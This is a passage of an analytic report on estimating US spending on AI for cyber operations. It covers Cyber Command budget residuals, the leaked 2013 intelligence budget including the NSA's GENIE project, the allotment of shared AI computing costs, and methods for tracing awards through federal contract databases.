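The ceiling would be correct only if the entire residual went to AI, with nothing left for conventional software, sensors or network equipment. The actual figure is the floor plus some share of the residual, and the budget summary contains no evidence about that share. The command's AI spending is $15 million if the share is 1% and $104 million if it is 10%. Taking the midpoint, about $500 million, assumes that half the residual is AI, which would be hard to defend.

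The ceiling also depends on how much detail officials publish. Without the figures for the headquarters and the Cyber Mission Force, the residual would have been $2.6 billion, even though the command would have spent the same amount on AI. The technology overview has yet another layout. GovWin IQ reports that officials stopped listing the headquarters separately in the 2025 budget and seem to have moved its amount into the Cyber Mission Force line. The review puts the other organizations' share at $2.9 billion, which leaves about $2.5 billion for that line and no unexplained billion.

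The ceiling could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the two subtracted lines contain no AI. The Cyber Mission Force may well pay for AI software out of its running costs. Strictly, the summary supports no upper limit for Cyber Command below $2.6 billion. For cyberspace operations as a whole, adding the other organizations' $2.8 billion to the command's residual raises the ceiling to $3.8 billion.

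### What the missing billion probably is

The residual is probably less secret than it looks. The headquarters and the Cyber Mission Force together receive $1.6 billion, the same as Cyber Command's entire operation and maintenance appropriation for 2025. If those two lines make up that appropriation, the rest must be research and procurement, and the command publishes justification books for both.

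Congress gave Cyber Command $886.0 million for research in the 2026 annual act, and HigherGov's *Cyberspace Operations* lists a procurement request of $73.4 million. The sum, $959.4 million, is within the range that rounding allows. The Pentagon has a separate portfolio called "cyber research and development", but it had only $611.9 million in 2026, less than Cyber Command's research alone. Officials must therefore count some of the command's research elsewhere, which would explain why research money appears under operations.

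However, matches like this can mislead. HigherGov lists a request of $903.0 million for the command's largest research element, and HigherGov's *CYBERCOM Activities* lists $30.2 million for a smaller one. Adding the $73.4 million for procurement gives $1,006.6 million, which also fits the residual. But this sum omits four of the command's research elements, and the $903.0 million may include reconciliation money. With enough budget lines to choose from, some combination will match almost any residual, so an analyst should decide which lines belong in the sum before adding them.

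If the residual is research and procurement, the analyst can read the budget books to see what each project does. The analyst then has to estimate how much of each project counts as AI, which is easier than working out what a billion dollars with no description pays for.

### The same calculation for 2027

For 2027 the Department of War requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations: $4.1 billion for Cyber Command and $3.6 billion for other organizations. The overview does not break down the command's money, so the analyst has to subtract the appropriations reported elsewhere. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* reports that the command asked for $303.7 million for operation and maintenance, $103 million for procurement and $1.7 billion for research, which the Pentagon's own research table lists more exactly as $1,781.9 million. Subtracting these three amounts from $4.1 billion leaves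 about $1.9 billion.

The lower bound is the AI project's $138 million. That amount was already subtracted as part of the research money, so adding it back to the residual gives an upper bound of about $2.0 billion. Including the other organizations' $3.6 billion raises the upper bound to about $5.6 billion.

The 2027 residual is almost double the 2026 one, probably because the two contain different things. The $303.7 million for operation and maintenance in 2027 is close to the $314 million for the headquarters in 2026 and far below the command's usual $1.6 billion, so it probably excludes the Cyber Mission Force. If so, the 2027 residual is mostly the force's running costs, which the 2026 calculation subtracted. The next table compares the two years on that assumption, in millions of dollars.

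| Cyber Command | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 314 | 304 |
| Cyber Mission Force | 1,300 | 1,911 (residual) |
| Research and procurement | 986 (residual) | 1,885 |
| Total | 2,600 | 4,100 |

On this reading, the headquarters hardly changes, the Cyber Mission Force grows by about $0.6 billion, and research and procurement grow by $0.9 billion. Reconciliation money is unlikely to explain the $1.9 billion, because the line-by-line list in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes nothing for Cyber Command. The figure for the Cyber Mission Force comes from subtraction, though, and the operation and maintenance book would be a much better source.

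The ceiling for Cyber Command was about 200 times the floor in 2026 and is about 15 times the floor in 2027. Although the ceiling rose, the range narrowed proportionally, entirely because officials put the AI label on more money, which raised the floor.

Two requests outside Cyber Command could widen the range again. The reconciliation request for 2027 includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with details available only at a higher classification. The name refers to AI but not cyber, so an analyst cannot include any of it in the floor. Officials also requested $500 million for AI projects with four stated purposes, including support for cyber operations. An equal split would give that purpose $125 million, almost as much as Cyber Command's own AI project, but there is no evidence that the split is equal. Some of this money may already be in the $3.6 billion for other organizations,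 so adding it to the ceiling without checking could count it twice.

Cyber Command's figures also help explain the gap between the two department-wide totals for 2027, $20.5 billion and $11.3 billion. MeriTalk's amounts for the services, defense-wide programs and Cyber Command add up to $11.3 billion, including $2.1 billion for Cyber Command. The $20.5 billion total includes $4.1 billion for the command. That $2 billion difference accounts for just over a fifth of the $9.2 billion gap. The rest could be classified programs, or cybersecurity work that the lower total leaves out. The $20.5 billion total is the better starting point for a ceiling because it covers more, but the $11.3 billion total is more useful for comparing the services because MeriTalk gives each one's share.

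### Money that passes through the Air Force

The Air Force department's budget covers the Air Force and the Space Force, along with money that goes directly to other agencies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare*, this pass-through money has made up about 21% to 22% of the department's total in past years. The 2027 request was $397.3 billion, so the same share would be $83 billion to $87 billion.

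In its 2027 budget data, the Pentagon lists $74.3 billion of its request as unspecified classified programs, up from $54.6 billion in 2026. The magazine says it is unclear how much of this belongs to the Air Force and how much goes to other agencies, so the total can't be used as an estimate of the pass-through money. The Air Force's own part could in principle be anything from none to all of it.

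Dividing one number by the other does not show how much of the $74.3 billion goes to other agencies. If the department passes $85 billion to them, at least $10.7 billion of that must be outside the $74.3 billion, but the $74.3 billion could still include many of the Air Force's own secret programs. The article also gives about $264 billion as the Air Force's budget after pass-through, but its own table lists that figure as the Air Force's full 2026 total. Subtracting it from the 2027 total therefore gives one year's growth, $57.7 billion, rather than the amount the Air Force passes to other agencies.

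Pass-through money can cause double counting. Suppose the Air Force's budget includes $2 billion for another agency's network intrusion program, and a separate source lists the same $2 billion in that agency's own budget. Adding the two gives $4 billion for a $2 billion program. Adding the published intelligence totals to the defense budget carries the same risk, because the two overlap.

Adding all $74.3 billion to a ceiling for cyber spending would make the ceiling too high to be useful. MeriTalk puts the Air Force's cyber-related request at $2.2 billion, about 3% of that amount. The $3.6 billion for organizations other than Cyber Command is a better limit. The Pentagon counts classified programs in its cyber budget, so whatever it classes as cyberspace operations in the Air Force's secret accounts has to fit within that $3.6 billion. The limit misses only work that officials count as something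 else, such as intelligence collection. The leaked 2013 budget includes accounts for some of this work, such as GENIE, an NSA program for breaking into foreign networks.

Growth in the classified amount is also weak evidence of hidden AI spending. The amount rose by 36% between 2026 and 2027, but the whole department's budget rose by 30%. Most of the increase would have happened if classified programs had kept the same share of the budget, so a new secret program, for AI or anything else, isn't needed to explain it.

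### Computing that many users share

The Pentagon's largest AI request for 2027 is public, but an analyst cannot tell how much of it is for cyber operations. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan called the "AI Arsenal". Officials want to build highly secure data centers at several sites and equip them with supercomputers and graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems. A Pentagon official said the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government.

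The $29.5 billion, for equipment through the Office of the Secretary, is part of the $46.0 billion that the Department of War requested for what it calls "Sovereign AI Infrastructure." The rest is $4.2 billion for procurement and $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks. The equipment line also includes $1.0 billion for an unrelated investment fund, so its $30.5 billion total overstates the AI portion. All of this depends on Congress passing another reconciliation act.

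One way to allot a share of the computing cost to cyber is by budget. Cyberspace operations make up $7.7 billion, or 0.53%, of the Pentagon's $1,450 billion request, so this method assigns them 0.53% of the computing cost. Anyone can repeat the calculation from public figures. But it assumes that a dollar spent on submarines or barracks creates as much demand for computing as a dollar spent on cyber, so it probably gives cyber too little.

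The other way is to divide the cost by use. If cyber teams take up 10% of the processor time, they are assigned 10% of the cost. This is closer to what an accountant would want, because it follows how the machines are used. But these data centers do not exist yet, so there are no usage figures, and the processor-time percentages in the table are assumptions.

| Basis for allotting the $29.5 billion | Cyber's share | Amount |
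|---|---|---|
| Budget, cyberspace operations only | 0.53% | $157 million |
| Budget, all cyberspace activities | 1.4% | $417 million |
| Processor time, if cyber uses 5% | 5% | $1.48 billion |
| Processor time, if cyber uses 10% | 10% | $2.95 billion |

The highest figure is almost 19 times the lowest. Even the lowest is larger than Cyber Command's whole $138 million AI project, so any estimate that includes shared computing depends mainly on the rule for dividing it. The amounts cover both defense and offense, and separating them would require another assumption.

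The estimate also depends on how many years the money covers. Data centers and chips last for years, and the Pentagon calls the $46.0 billion a multi-year investment. If an analyst spreads the $29.5 billion over five years, cyberspace operations get $31 million a year under the budget method and $590 million a year under the 10% assumption. These yearly amounts are fairer to compare with an AI project's annual spending.

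Analysts can reasonably leave out shared computing when they estimate how much extra the government spends because it wants AI for hacking, on the grounds that the Pentagon would build the data centers even if no cyber team used them. Leaving it out would understate the total resources behind such work, since a large language model cannot run without computers. In both cases the allotted amount should have its own row and stay out of the floor, which ought to contain only money that officials have tied to AI in cyber operations.

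### Evidence that narrows the range

The yearly change in a budget line can limit estimates of how much new AI spending it contains. GovWin IQ reports that the Cyber Mission Force line grew by $88 million between 2025 and 2026, while total funding for cyberspace operations fell by $114 million, so funding for other organizations must have fallen by about $200 million. If AI spending in the Cyber Mission Force line grew by more than $88 million, other spending in that line must have fallen.

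This reasoning relies on the earlier year's figure, which may be wrong. In the 2026 request, officials lowered their figure for 2024 cyber spending by just over $1 billion, mostly in cyberspace operations. GovWin IQ could not find the reason. The revision was as large as Cyber Command's 2026 residual. An analyst should take both years from the same edition of a document where possible, and not read much into a change of a few hundred million dollars between editions.

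Oversight reports are often the most direct help because they can include details that summaries omit. The Congressional Research Service's two figures for Cyber Command cut the unexplained amount from $2.6 billion to $1 billion. The same report identifies $62.5 million in the command's procurement budget for sensors and for equipment that teams use to look for intruders. That money is mainly for defense, so it lowers the upper estimate of spending on offensive AI, but not on AI overall, since some of the sensors may use machine learning.

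Testimony is less precise but can rule out explanations. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary responsible for cyber policy, told a House subcommittee that the plan for reforming Cyber Command prioritizes deeper skills over a larger force, as MeriTalk reported. Additional personnel are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the apparent $0.6 billion increase in the Cyber Mission Force's running costs. Training, contractors and software are more likely explanations, and any of them could include AI. At the same hearing, Representative Pat Fallon asked why the request did not seem to support the reform more fully. Because the reform includes building expertise in AI, the exchange is a mild reason not to assume that AI accounts for most of the increase.

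Analysts can use staffing figures to estimate how much of a residual is ordinary payroll. Suppose an office has $100 million in undescribed spending and 300 civilian employees who cost $200,000 each. Their pay accounts for $60 million, so the office can have spent at most $40 million on AI tools and everything else it buys. The calculation should leave out soldiers, whose pay comes from separate military personnel appropriations. Subtracting their pay from an operation and maintenance account would make the ceiling on AI spending too low.

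## What the leaked 2013 US intelligence budget showed

Analysts can seldom check their estimates of hidden spending, because the agencies keep the figures secret. Fiscal year 2013 is the exception, because the intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked gives program amounts that outsiders could previously only guess at. A few of its pages break down one hacking project's budget into pay, contracts and equipment. Analysts can compare these amounts with what a careful reader of open budgets would have concluded.

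### What came out, and what was public before

The main document was a 178-page summary of the National Intelligence Program's $52.6 billion request to Congress. Gellman and Miller (2013), in *Revealed*, noted that the government had released the program's total every year since 2007 but never how it used the money. The government first released the total for the Military Intelligence Program in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations*. The leaked figures were still classified, so the report could not discuss them.

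*The Washington Post* consulted officials about what to withhold. It published a 17-page extract, still available on Wikimedia Commons as *Extracts of FY 2013 Intelligence Budget, volume 1* (2013), and a separate 26-page set of tables. More pages came out later, including the exhibit for GENIE, the NSA's main project for breaking into foreign networks. That exhibit belongs to a different and much longer volume on the code-breaking and interception agencies. The *Post* reported GENIE's total in 2013, but the exhibit appeared only in January 2015, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* released hundreds of pages of NSA documents, according to a timeline by the digital-rights group EFF.

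FCW's *Leaked documents clarify classified IT spending* (2013) lists $1,024 million for "computer network operations" at the NSA and $685 million at the CIA. Together that is $1.7 billion, or 3.2% of the whole intelligence budget request. An analyst who looked only at the armed forces and the NSA would have missed the CIA's share, which was two-thirds as large as the NSA's.

### GENIE, divided by appropriation

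NSA's *Computer Network Operations GENIE* requests $651.7 million for 2013 and shows which appropriation pays for each part of the project. The table is in millions of dollars, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Part of GENIE | Operation and maintenance | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable Tools | 123.7 | 204.9 | – | 328.6 |
| GENIE Operations | 156.5 | 5.0 | – | 161.5 |
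| Foundation Platforms | 49.4 | 22.7 | – | 72.1 |
| VALIANTEAGLE | 0.6 | 42.9 | 5.6 | 49.0 |
| Point Solutions | 13.6 | 26.9 | – | 40.5 |
| Total | 343.9 | 302.3 | 5.6 | 651.7 |

A reader who searched only research lines would have found $302.3 million and missed $349.5 million, or 54% of the project. The search would have found much of the money for building tools, because most of it is research money, but it would have missed nearly all the money for running the operations, 97% of which is operation and maintenance. Cyber Command's AI project is also a research line, so the cost of using whatever it builds will probably appear elsewhere.

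Multiplying a project's research money by 2.16, GENIE's ratio, is not a safe way to estimate its total budget, as two more exhibits from the same request show. *Computer Network Operations SIGINT Enabling* (2013) covers a project that worked with technology companies, sometimes covertly, to make commercial products easier to intercept. Research made up $136.4 million of its $254.9 million budget, so the multiplier would overstate the total by 15%. A language research project had $28.2 million of research money out of $29.4 million, so the multiplier would give twice the true total. The ratio depends on how much of a project is day-to-day operation, which an outsider usually has to judge from the description.

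Even within GENIE, the ratio changed for reasons unrelated to the work. Research money fell 7%, from $323.9 million in 2012 to $302.3 million in 2013. But the 2012 figure included about $26 million for 191 civilian positions, and the 2013 figure included none. The other two exhibits show the same change, so the NSA had apparently moved civilian pay to operation and maintenance. Excluding that pay, GENIE's research money rose by about 1.5%.

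### People, war funding and the military share

The request covered 1,231 civilian and 639 military positions. The civilian pay lines add up to about $173 million, or roughly $141,000 per position, an actual figure that can be used in the kind of payroll calculation described in the previous section. Contract services came to about $411 million, or 63% of the total. The position counts exclude contractors, so an analyst who counted only government staff would have seriously underestimated the effort.

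GENIE's budget lists no dollars for its 639 military positions, a third of the project's government workforce, because the armed services pay their own people from other accounts. If each position cost as much as a civilian one, they would add $90 million and bring the project to about $740 million. This estimate is rough because military pay and benefits work differently.

The $651.7 million request also included $62.5 million from outside the ordinary budget, for overseas contingency operations, the budget category for wars at the time. That part fell by $11.7 million from 2012 while the base budget rose by $27.2 million, so GENIE grew by 2% with war funding included or 5% without it. Growth rates today similarly depend on whether the analyst counts reconciliation money.

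The exhibit also has a note, attached to only one item, that the request reflects just the national intelligence portion and that another volume describes the military portion. That item is a joint investment in intercepting new wireless networks. But elsewhere the NSA wrote that its hacking unit used Military Intelligence Program money to prepare the same infrastructure and tools for military operations, and that GENIE supported operations under Cyber Command's direction. So $651.7 million is a minimum for the project, and part of what Cyber Command could do in 2013 was funded from a budget other than its own.

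Even with secret figures, subtracting the best-known offensive project from a cyber budget does not show that the rest is defensive. The Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a reprint of a *Post* story, put defensive work at roughly a third of the NSA's $1.02 billion for cyber operations. Subtracting GENIE, the best-known offensive project, does leave 36%. But the same budget heading includes SIGINT Enabling, whose stated work was to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption, and subtracting that too leaves only about $117 million, or 11%. The reporters may have counted everything outside GENIE as defense, or they may have had another table that divides the money differently.

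### What a search for AI would have found

GENIE's exhibit has no line for AI and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The closest item is a goal for 2013 to automate certain operations and so "reduce the number of manual interactive operations required". The exhibit gives no amount for this goal.

The NSA had a practical reason to want automation. According to the Daily Herald story, it had software implants active on 68,975 machines in 2011 but made full use of only 8,448 of them, about 12%, because people had to operate them by remote control. (The story gives GENIE's staff as 1,870, but that is the 2013 request. The exhibit shows 1,566 positions for 2011.) The wording doesn't support recording this as an early case of AI in offensive cyber operations, because a fixed script that repeats the same steps on many machines would fit the description just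 as well as a system that learns.

The exhibit for the language project, published in The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015), lists $29.4 million for turning speech into text, translating by machine, and picking out names and the relations between them. Most people would call that AI, but the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear here either, and "machine learning" appears only once, in a line about working with companies and universities. The project belongs under AI but not under offense, because it processes communications that the NSA has already collected and is not part of any intrusion.

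Other AI work was harder to find in the budget. Another page that The Intercept published gives the number of voice files the NSA had made searchable by text under Analytics Modernization, a project with a budget of about $422 million. Speech recognition clearly accounted for some of that money, but the page does not show how much.

A keyword search for AI in these exhibits therefore needs words for tasks, such as "automated", "speech-to-text", "translation" and "extraction", just as a search for hacking projects does. These words will also return many irrelevant records, so the error rates have to be measured. Searching only for "artificial intelligence" would also distort trends. It would find nothing in the 2013 exhibits and $138 million in Cyber Command's 2027 request. Some of that difference is new work and some is relabeling, and a keyword count cannot separate the two.

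### Where the outside estimates had failed

The biggest surprise was the CIA's request for $14.7 billion, which Gellman and Miller wrote "vastly exceeds outside estimates". Observers had long thought the NSA was the largest agency, according to *Whistleblower Reveals U.S. Spy Agencies' Secret Budget* (Schwellenbach, 2013), but it had $10.8 billion.

The last public breakdown before the leak dated from 1994, when a congressional committee published one by mistake. The Hill's *CIA gets growing chunk of $53B ‘black budget’ for intelligence* recalled that the CIA then had $4.8 billion out of $43.4 billion in 2012 dollars, or 11%. An analyst in early 2013 who applied that share to the new total would have estimated the CIA's request at $5.8 billion. The true request was two and a half times as large, because the agency's share had risen to 28% as it built up its counterterrorism work, including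 drone strikes.

Open budgets did contain a trace of this money. The Congressional Research Service reported that over 90% of the National Intelligence Program falls within the defense budget. That leaves at most $5.3 billion of the $52.6 billion outside it, so the defense budget must have held at least $9.4 billion of the CIA's request. Analysts had noticed large unexplained sums there. *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (Harrison, 2009) identified about $35.8 billion of classified procurement and research money in the 2010 request. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom* reported that $17 billion of that total was Air Force procurement, 42% of everything the service planned to buy.

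Analysts could estimate the hidden sum reasonably well by subtracting the known budget lines, but they could not tell which agencies the money belonged to. Years later, the Federation of American Scientists would still write only that the Air Force budget "may also include" funds passed through to the CIA. The Air Force budget still carries pass-through money, so this problem affects current estimates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts the Air Force department's pass-through money for 2027 at $52.3 billion, or 13.4% of its plan. That is far less than the $83 billion to $87 billion that the shares of past years would suggest, which is another reason not to rely on an old share.

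Some estimates were close. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed to a June 2013 news report that had put the NSA's budget at about $10 billion, 7% below the actual request. Some other estimates look wrong only because they used a different definition of the budget. FAS's *ODNI Document Suggests a Larger Intelligence Budget* derived a 2005 total of $60 billion from two official figures, the $42 billion that contractors seemed to have received and a slide showing that their share of the budget was 70%. The government later gave the national program's budget as $39.8 billion, which makes the estimate look 50% too high. But the contractor figure may have included the military intelligence program, which had $20 billion in 2007, the earliest year on record. If that program was about the same size in 2005, the estimate was almost exact for the two programs combined.

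FCW's comparison of classified computing budgets is similarly hard to judge. Public figures for 2014 implied that the Pentagon's classified information technology budget was at least $5.4 billion. FCW added up the leaked budget lines for 2013 and got $8.1 billion, which it presented as considerably more than anyone had thought. But its total includes civilian agencies such as the CIA, and it counts $1.7 billion of network operations as information technology, although GENIE's money went largely to salaries and contractors. Ordinary office and network systems at the leading agencies came to $4.7 billion. The $5.4 billion estimate is therefore a third too low if FCW's total is the right measure, but too high if only those ordinary systems count.

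### The 231 offensive operations

The leaked budget also showed that US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, nearly three-quarters of them against top-priority targets, according to the Daily Herald story. The document had few other details about the operations.

Dividing GENIE's 2011 spending of $615.2 million by the 231 operations gives a nearly meaningless unit cost of $2.7 million. Most of GENIE's work was espionage, which US doctrine calls exploitation, while the 231 operations were meant to disrupt or manipulate something. The count also covers the intelligence services together, and the CIA had its own large cyber unit. Dividing the same spending by the 68,975 active implants gives about $8,900 each, which is no better as a price because an implant can stay in place for years and one tool can serve thousands of machines.

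The story takes its definition of an offensive operation from a presidential directive of October 2012, eight months after the budget went to Congress. The officials who counted 231 operations may therefore have used a different definition.

Operations meant to do damage numbered in the hundreds, while implants for spying numbered in the tens of thousands. Most of the cost of intrusion was presumably in gaining and keeping access, which serves both spying and doing damage, so the budget does not show the cost of offense alone.

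The GENIE exhibit lists a $25.1 million increase over 2012 for "additional" purchases of software flaws and for work on keeping tools in place on their targets. Press accounts often cite this sum as what the NSA spent on buying flaws, but the exhibit does not give the full amount.

### How far the check reaches

All of these figures come from a single year's US budget. The exhibits show actual amounts for 2011 and enacted amounts for 2012, which helps with short trends, but the 2013 amounts are requests. Congress granted about as much as the program had requested, and automatic spending cuts then reduced the total from $52.7 billion to $49.0 billion, according to FAS's *Intelligence Budget Data*. How much of the cut fell on GENIE is unknown. The leaked summary did not cover the Military Intelligence Program, which had $19.2 billion before the same cuts.

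Editors chose which parts of the budget to print after hearing from officials about what might do harm, and journalists later published the project exhibits they found newsworthy, so large and dramatic intrusion projects are probably overrepresented. A routine project that bought data storage for the same hackers would have been less likely to become public, and its split between research and running costs might be very different from GENIE's.

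Officials wrote this request more than ten years before the release of ChatGPT, when nobody was buying large language models, so it can't show how an intelligence agency budgets for them or the computing they need. It can still show how the NSA budgeted for people, tools and contractors, and there is no strong reason to think that the accounting has changed completely since then.

No later disclosure comes close to the leak. The other entries for 2013 and after in FAS's list of intelligence budget documents are official totals, short summaries and redacted books. Officials withheld almost all the numbers in the intelligence director's budget book for 2013, according to FAS's *ODNI Budget Justifications, 2011-2013 (Redacted)*. The Black Vault, an archive of government records, requested the 2015, 2016 and 2018 budget books of the agency that runs US spy satellites. The agency refused to release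 any part of them, and the appeals failed.

An analyst who wants a current figure has little choice but to scale up the 2013 one, and the result can be far off. Applying the 2013 share for NSA and CIA network operations, 3.2%, to the $73.3 billion that the National Intelligence Program received in 2025 gives about $2.4 billion. If that share has since changed by as much as the CIA's share did between 1994 and 2013, in either direction, the true amount could be anywhere from $0.9 billion to $6.0 billion. An unknown part of that would be for AI.

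## Tracing AI and cyber money through US contract databases

Budgets, whether published or leaked, mostly show what agencies plan to spend. Contract records show how much of that money they have committed to outside firms, and to which ones. Analysts can use these records to identify suppliers of AI for cyber operations, but reporting rules keep many of the most interesting purchases out of the databases.

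### Which website to use

Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, report each award to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS). For years anyone could search these records at FPDS.gov, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the system, closed the search page on February 24, 2026. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) names SAM.gov as the only authoritative place to search federal contracts. Anyone can search there after creating an account, according to *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. Some analysts instead download records in bulk through a data feed. In August 2026 GSA still planned to retire that feed before the fiscal year ended, according to *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov*.

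USAspending needs no account, but it omits many of the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), testimony on behalf of GAO, identified $77.5 billion of defense agreements from fiscal years 2021 to 2025 that were on SAM.gov but not on USAspending. The Treasury Department believes agencies should not report these agreements to USAspending, because the transparency laws do not mention them. GAO has suggested that Congress add them to the law.

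A search on USAspending alone would have missed a $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and Cyber Command. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, the journalist Jack Poulson blamed this gap and the new login requirement for the lack of attention to the deal. He wrote that it was the company's largest public payout from the federal government, yet the only discussion of it was a post on LinkedIn.

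### The fields that matter

The Pentagon's reporting instructions, *PGI 204.6*, define what officials enter in each field of a contract record. An analyst mostly needs six of them.

| Field | What it contains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting office | Code of the office that signed the contract | The office may be buying for someone else |
| Funding office | Code of the office that needed the purchase | There is one code even if several offices paid |
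| Product or service code | Category of the largest part of the purchase | Smaller parts, such as an AI component, disappear |
| Description | A few words on what the agency is buying | Officials sometimes enter a code name |
| Action obligation | Money committed or taken back | Later changes can raise or lower the total |
| Base and all options value | The ceiling value | The agency may never spend most of it |

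The budget account is missing from this list because the Pentagon stopped requiring it in FPDS in July 2016. An analyst has to look for it on USAspending instead. Cyber Command's research money is in account 97 0400, which covers research by defense-wide agencies. The account also funds DARPA and many others, so it narrows the search much less than a program element would.

Each change to a contract creates a new entry with two figures, the amount of the change and the running total. Adding up the running totals can count the same money more than once. Suppose an agency commits $2 million, later adds $1 million and then takes back $0.5 million. The correct total is $2.5 million. The running totals are $2 million, $3 million and $2.5 million, which add up to $7.5 million, three times the correct amount.

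The Pentagon commits money through each order under an umbrella contract, not through the contract itself. The contract's record therefore shows a ceiling value and no obligations, and an analyst has to find the orders to learn how much the Pentagon has committed.

### What the reporting rules leave out

Under *Subpart 4.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government buying, agencies do not report a contract if the required data would be classified. They can also leave out a contract when another legal authority allows it, for example because reporting it would compromise national security. The Pentagon's instructions exclude contracts, agreements and orders "that are themselves classified." An unclassified contract can still support secret work, which probably explains why some purchases for military hackers appear in the database.

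A contract may appear in the database without the supplier's name. If naming the firm could endanger the mission or the people involved, the contracting officer may enter a generic identifier that many suppliers share. An analyst who searches by company will miss these records, but can still find them by searching by buying office.

The NSA signs unclassified contracts under the name Maryland Procurement Office, with award numbers that begin with H98230. An analyst should search for that name and prefix as well as for the agency. The results will include only unclassified awards, typically for research at universities and companies, so a short list is not evidence that the NSA buys little AI for hacking.

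Defense contracts also appear late, because the Pentagon withholds each record for 90 days after signing to reduce the risk to military operations. A search on December 5, 2026 finds nothing signed after September 6, so it misses most of the last month of the fiscal year. In September 2025, Cyber Command signed at least two of the awards discussed below.

Small purchases may never appear in the databases, because agencies must report ordinary contracts only above a threshold. *Contract Award Data*, a SAM.gov help page, gives the threshold as $10,000, but the government adjusts it for inflation, so an analyst should check the current figure. The Pentagon, however, reports orders under an umbrella contract whatever their size. The threshold leaves little spending out of the databases overall, but a small team's subscription to a commercial AI model could easily fall below it.

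Subcontracts are a much bigger gap. GAO estimated that about 70% of second-phase awards in two federal research programs for small businesses had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it reviewed had any such information on USAspending. This matters for AI because model developers often reach the military through another firm. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), states that Anthropic has given the military access to its model through systems run by Palantir and Amazon, so a search for Anthropic's own contracts would find none of that money.

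Some of the available subcontract data is badly wrong. GAO found one subaward listed at $1 quintillion. Poulson reported that a security researcher had planted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI to show how easy it was. An analyst should confirm any surprising subaward with a second source.

### A search, step by step

The best place to start is the office that spends the money. The Cyber Procurement Office, code HB0001, issues Cyber Command's contracts, and the funding office code on the contract records is HBHQ01. An analyst should search for both codes because other agencies can sign contracts on the command's behalf.

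This search returns HigherGov's *NNG15SC82B-HB000126F0001*, an order for ordinary network switches that an analyst can discard. It also returns HigherGov's *NNG15SC82B-HB000125F0027*, an order for Hack The Box, a service that teaches hacking through practical exercises. Cyber Command placed both orders under a NASA umbrella contract, so an analyst who sorted them only by the umbrella contract's owner would mistake them for space spending. HigherGov's *HB000125C0011* covers a license and training for VulnCheck, a service that tracks software flaws and the exploits that use them. None of the three records shows whether the product uses AI.

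A fourth record, HigherGov's *HB000126C0002*, is much less informative. Its only description of the contract is "Boomerangrecoil." The supplier is Nightwing, an intelligence and cyber contractor, and the work is at Fort Meade. The Pentagon's instructions call for plain English without jargon, but the contracting office seems to have entered a code name. A word search for AI or hacking would not find this contract. An analyst who found it another way could record only that it is probably cyber work and may or may not involve AI.

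The next step is to search the whole database for each relevant supplier, using the unique identifier in its records. OpenAI's agreements with Cyber Command and with the Pentagon's central AI office have the same supplier identifier, but different offices signed them and they have different product codes, one for information technology and the other for training. A search by office or product code would find only one of the agreements.

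The third step is a keyword search, which catches purchases involving offices and suppliers the analyst had not thought of. It is a poor starting point because contract descriptions are so short.

Finally, the Pentagon's daily contract announcements help fill the 90-day gap because they come out around the time of signing, though they cover only larger awards. They also often name the appropriation. For example, the announcement of OpenAI's agreement with the AI office identifies the money as fiscal 2025 research funds, a detail the FPDS fields do not provide.

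### Ceiling values and obligations

That OpenAI agreement shows how far a ceiling value can exceed the money committed. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement for prototypes of advanced AI for combat and office work, but it committed just under $2 million at signing, or about 1% (Breaking Defense, 2025). The article also noted that the work was due to finish in July 2026, while many large Pentagon technology contracts run for years. The short schedule made it more plausible that OpenAI would receive the rest soon.

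It had not done so by the end of March 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that officials had extended the agreement to June 2027 but had still committed only $2.0 million. The record also gives the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, not $200 million. Officials probably entered only the funded part in the ceiling field. An analyst using ceiling values from the announcements would therefore count a hundred times as much for this agreement as one using the database.

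Little of OpenAI's $200 million Defense Department agreement can be counted as spending on AI for cyber operations. According to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*, the company listed "proactive cyber defense" as one of several possible uses, along with analyzing data on military purchases. There is no separate amount for cyber and no mention of offense.

Other awards fall between 1% and 100%. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. The Palantir figures come from Toh and Ayoub, and the information on Cyber Command's agreements with OpenAI and Dragos comes from HigherGov's *HB00012690001* and *HB00012597000-HB00012597001*.

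| Award | Obligated | Ceiling value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, software for the Army | 71 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, prototypes for the Pentagon's AI office | 2.0 | 200 (as announced) | 1% |
| Dragos, network mapping for Cyber Command | 1.4 | 50.0 | 3% |
| Hack The Box, training for Cyber Command | 0.4 | 2.3 | 16% |
| Nightwing, "Boomerangrecoil" for Cyber Command | 2.3 | 7.9 | 29% |
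| Palantir, Gotham licenses for special operations | 276 | 278 | 99% |
| OpenAI, AI platform training for Cyber Command | 3.5 | 3.5 | 100% |

The four Cyber Command awards have a combined ceiling value of $63.7 million, but the command had obligated only $7.5 million. Most of the difference comes from the Dragos order, which was due to end in May 2026, eight months after it began. No single percentage would convert ceiling values into spending. Analysts should total the obligations and report ceiling values in a separate column, as a sign of what the agency might buy later.

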